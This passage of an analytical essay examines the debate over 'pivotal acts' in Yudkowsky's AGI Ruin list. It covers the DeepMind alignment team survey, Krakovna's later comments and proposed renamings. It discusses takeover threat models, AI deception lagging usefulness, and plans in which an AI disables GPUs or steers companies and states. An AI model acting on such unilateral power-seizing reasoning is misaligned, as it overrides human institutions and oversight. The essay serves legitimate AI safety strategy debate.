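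But Bensinger's reply doesn't answer the commenter's other point, that people who start with pivotal acts tend to go on dividing continuous things into two kinds. They class systems as either "strong", and so able to perform a pivotal act, or "weak", and then class tools for looking inside systems by which of the two kinds they work on. Point 7 relies on this sort of division. If ability varies along many dimensions, and systems of different strength can each do part of the job, it may be true that no weak system can perform a pivotal act, but we couldn't infer from this how much weak systems can achieve.

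Raemon took a position between the two. Raemon wrote that people who dislike the idea should drop the term instead of weakening its meaning, but that the idea does force them to explain how the acute risk period will end. Many vague plans sound helpful but don't end it, even in combination. Raemon allowed that a plan may not have to end the period by itself, as long as it belongs to a group of plans that could do so together.

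### What the DeepMind team did

The confusion over definitions affected the only published survey of a leading laboratory's team on the whole list. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team anonymously rated each point on a scale from agreement to disagreement and added comments. The ratings for each point are sorted from most to least favourable, so readers can't match a person's rating of point 6 with the same person's rating of point 7.

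The ratings are harder to interpret for two reasons. All eight researchers had read the full list before, but when they rated a point, some looked back at Yudkowsky's text and others looked only at a one- or two-sentence summary. The team also used a single scale for whether a point was true and how much it mattered to the risk of catastrophe. People often accepted a statement but didn't think it made catastrophe much more likely, and many of them chose "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". An "unclear" could therefore mean that a rater had no idea whether a point was true, or that they were sure it was true but thought it hardly mattered. The team later concluded that it should have collected two separate scores.

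The researchers largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (point 2) and that skills carry over to tasks nobody wants the AI to do (point 8). They were less convinced by the claims about how to respond to the danger. Point 6 was one of the four points they rejected most, and they were divided on all the other points in the table below.

| Point | Shorthand in the survey | Overall result | Published comments |
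|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can't cooperate to avoid AGI | Split | 3 unclear, 1 mostly disagrees |
| 5 | Narrow AI is insufficient | Split | 2 agree, 3 disagree |
| 6 | Pivotal act is necessary | Mostly rejected | 1 mostly agrees, 2 unclear, 2 disagree |
| 7 | There are no weak pivotal acts | Split | 3 agree with conditions, 1 disagrees |
| 9 | A pivotal act is a dangerous regime | Split | 2 agree with conditions, 1 mostly disagrees, 1 disagrees |
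| 30 | Powerful vs understandable | Split | 2 disagree |

At most five of the eight researchers commented on any of these points, so the comments can't be read as a vote count. Both researchers who commented on point 30 disagreed with Yudkowsky, but the team called the point controversial, so some of those who didn't comment must have been more sympathetic to him.

### Cooperation and narrow AI

On point 4, nobody who commented thought a worldwide agreement would be easy. One researcher wrote that extreme things can happen in politics when circumstances are extreme enough. Another thought that cooperation between Western AI laboratories was feasible and might end the acute risk period, or at least buy time. Buying time now seems more realistic than ending the risk period. An agreement among Western companies would leave out Chinese developers, who are now only a few months behind, but it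 could still slow them down if they depend on copying the leaders.

The survey shortens point 5 to "Narrow AI is insufficient", which changes its meaning. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can solve the problem by building a "very weak" system, and a narrow system isn't necessarily weak. AlphaFold 2 is narrow but far better at its one task than any person. One researcher disagreed with point 5 because narrow AI might help people cooperate. Yudkowsky could accept that a powerful narrow system might do this and still maintain that a very weak one couldn't.

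Two others disagreed "more on principle". They thought researchers should try to reduce the risk with fairly narrow systems, but added that people still had to work out how. This is a reasonable research goal, but it doesn't show that such systems will be enough.

### Agreement that depends on the definition

In their summary of point 6, the researchers agreed with Yudkowsky that it was necessary to end the acute risk period, but they didn't accept that a few actors would have to end it through "a discrete unilateral action". Their individual comments varied more. One researcher mostly agreed with point 6 and objected only that "act" sounds like a single fast move, when a strategy that people can understand and carry out at their own pace is probably enough. Another thought that people could end the acute risk period without an AGI.

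The longest comment rejects Yudkowsky's whole picture. Its author suggests better uses for an AGI, such as persuading people to adopt stronger restrictions, explaining the danger of misalignment, designing better regulation and advancing alignment research faster than other AI research. In Yudkowsky's story, a tiny group has to save the world, but this researcher expected a tiny group to want to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of people would prefer many limited systems that still made them much richer. The task would then be to help the majority stop the small group. Popular support would make restrictions easier to pass, but a majority can still be too slow or badly organized to stop a few determined developers.

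The three researchers who agreed with point 7 in published comments all did so with conditions. One agreed if "pivotal act" means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action". Another agreed if the act has to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. The third added caveats about cooperation. The researcher who disagreed thought there might be an engineering solution that doesn't need a very capable general agent, or one that doesn't involve deploying any AI, even narrow AI.

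The second condition partly reflects how the team summarized point 7. The summary includes only the stricter of Yudkowsky's two standards, which is to prevent any other AGI from existing. Anyone who relied on the summary was judging a harder task than the one in Yudkowsky's opening sentence, which makes it easier to agree that no weak system could do it.

These conditions expose a weakness in Yudkowsky's argument. He needs points 6 and 7 to both be true, but each is most convincing under a different definition of "pivotal act". If the term means anything that ends the acute risk period, point 6 is almost certainly true, because the danger continues until something ends it. But point 7 is then doubtful, since many governments working together might end the danger with the help of harmless AI. If the term means a sudden move by a small group, point 7 is much more plausible, because a small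 group would need enormous power to overcome everybody else, but point 6 becomes doubtful, because a larger group might do the job more slowly. Someone could agree with point 6 under the first definition and point 7 under the second, and wrongly conclude that somebody has to align a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky himself doesn't make this mistake, since in both points he means an act done with an AGI. But he then has to show that people can't end the danger without an AGI, the step the DeepMind researchers doubted.

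The comments on point 9 show the same pattern. One researcher agreed, provided point 5 is true, and another agreed, provided a pivotal act is a discrete, powerful one. A third accepted that an AGI doing something pivotal isn't passively safe, and also expected people to run AGIs that are dangerous without doing anything pivotal. But they thought Yudkowsky was implying that people *should* run AGIs that do something pivotal, and they objected to that. Their published rating was "mostly disagree", though a single rating can't show both the agreement and the objection. The fourth thought that people, with or without narrow AI, could end the acute risk period before any system had dangerous capabilities.

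One researcher disagreed with point 30 because checking is easier than producing, as Christiano argues, and another disagreed because of the pivotal-act framing. The second reason has little bearing on whether people could check a powerful plan, since someone could reject the framing and still doubt that inspectors would find a trap hidden in a design for new inspection technology.

The team turned its disagreements into a list of questions that would settle them. One was how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world. Another was whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. A third was whether AI would become useful for alignment and cooperation before it became capable of advanced deception. People who disagree about what "pivotal act" means could still try to answer these questions, because none of them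 depends on the term.

### Krakovna's remarks and the limits of the survey

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who ran the survey, later said her colleagues thought pivotal acts were both unnecessary and undesirable, but mainly unnecessary. She believed most of them would give a low probability to a small group needing to change the whole situation through one discrete action. They also disliked the framing, partly for Critch's reasons. She didn't give a number. "Low" could mean 2 percent or 20 percent, and at 20 percent it would still be well worth preparing for the possibility.

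When LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2022 about a year later, Krakovna hadn't asked the team again, but she expected the ratings still to hold, perhaps with a slight shift towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation because governance had progressed and many more people had publicly acknowledged the risks. She thought AI's ability to deceive and manipulate had so far lagged a little behind its usefulness for alignment work, such as writing tests and criticizing other models' answers, but that this could change.

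She had also hoped that other groups would repeat the survey. A few people had asked for the template, but as far as she could tell nobody had used it. She was particularly interested in a version with separate ratings for whether a statement is true and how much it adds to the risk.

Eight people are too few to show what safety researchers generally believe. If the field were evenly divided on a point, a random eight would still split six to two or more unevenly about 29 percent of the time. The eight also weren't a random sample. They had chosen to work on alignment inside a company building advanced AI, which people who find Yudkowsky fully convincing might refuse to do. They could advise the company about its projects but had no power to stop them, so their answers don't show what DeepMind would do either.

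Their opinions were also not independent of Christiano's. The survey appeared nearly two months after his reply to the list, and several comments cite his disagreements by number. One calls point 3 of the list misleading and cites his first disagreement. Counting the eight and Christiano as nine separate critics would therefore overstate the significance of their agreement. The survey is better evidence that people who worked on these problems every day, and took the danger seriously, didn't find the strategic argument compelling.

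### Attempts to rename it

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc blames the term "pivotal act" for some of the disagreement. lc thinks it suggests one dramatic action, which leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help, and therefore how hopeless the situation is. lc points out that pausing AI progress, or building an aligned AI that can align its successor, takes different skills from burning all GPUs. If Yudkowsky thinks smaller contributions are hopelessly inadequate, lc would rather he just explained why.

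Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term. She says it brings in too many assumptions and tends to turn technical discussions into unproductive political ones. She prefers the phrase "AI defense system" for a defense against unaligned AI. This phrase leaves open what the system would look like, but somebody would still have to build an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in it.

Her phrase has one advantage, which is that a defense system sounds like something people keep running. A GPU burner also has to keep working after the first day, and the word "act" makes that easy to forget. But "defense" suggests waiting for an attack. If attackers have the advantage, the system would have to stop people from building lethal AI at all, which could be just as coercive as a pivotal act. Her phrase also doesn't cover a treaty that works without advanced AI, so it keeps the assumption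 that the DeepMind researchers questioned most.

MIRI has made a smaller change in its web edition of the list. Points 6 and 7 now refer to a "pivotal use", but the original term remains in points 11 and 30. The edition dates from March 2024 or later, because it cites a CNN story published that month about a report the US State Department had commissioned.

| Point | June 2022 | MIRI's later edition |
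|---|---|---|
| 6 | "We need to align the performance of some large task" | "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task" |
| 6 | "pivotal act" | "pivotal use" |
| 7 | "nobody in this community has successfully named" one | "nobody has successfully named" one |
| 7 | "pivotal weak act" | "pivotal weak use" |
| 11 and 30 | "pivotal act" | "pivotal act" |

"Use" makes it clearer that somebody has to be using an AI, so nobody should mistake a treaty for a counterexample to point 7. It also sounds slightly less aggressive. But the new version of point 6 still requires "some single very large thing", done while only one or a few actors have AGI, so the change would satisfy few of the people who objected to the framing.

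The other changes in wording may matter more. The first sentence of point 6 used to state what people need to do and now states what success in alignment would consist of. Somebody who thinks alignment is out of reach and wants a worldwide halt, as MIRI's leaders now do, can accept the new sentence without planning a pivotal act, although the next sentence still says that whoever has AGI must carry one out. In point 7, Yudkowsky originally claimed only that nobody in his community had named a pivotal weak act, as Critch's quotation of the 2022 text confirms. The later edition extends the claim to everybody. The broader claim would be stronger evidence if true, but it is harder to verify because MIRI can't have examined every proposal.

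In *We should think about the pivotal act again* (August 2025), Barten tried to improve the idea instead of the name. GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and some again expected a new method that would need little computing power and lead very quickly to a single, overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence. Barten thought that in that case everything would depend on alignment, and a pivotal act would be worth discussing again.

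He objected that Yudkowsky's examples focus too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. He mentioned burning all GPUs and a later version in which an AI subtly modifies them so that nobody can train AI on them. He asked what would stop people from building new GPUs in either case. The objection is even stronger in the future he was considering, because if a lethal system needs little computing power, an act that misses a small fraction of the world's processors may achieve nothing.

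Targeting people and power structures addresses the cause, since somebody has to decide to rebuild the chips, but it also makes the act more like government. While an AI that melts processors has to recognize them, one that prevents people from wanting, ordering or financing new ones has to influence companies and states for as long as the danger lasts. Whoever controls it would have the sort of power that Christiano expects governments to resist.
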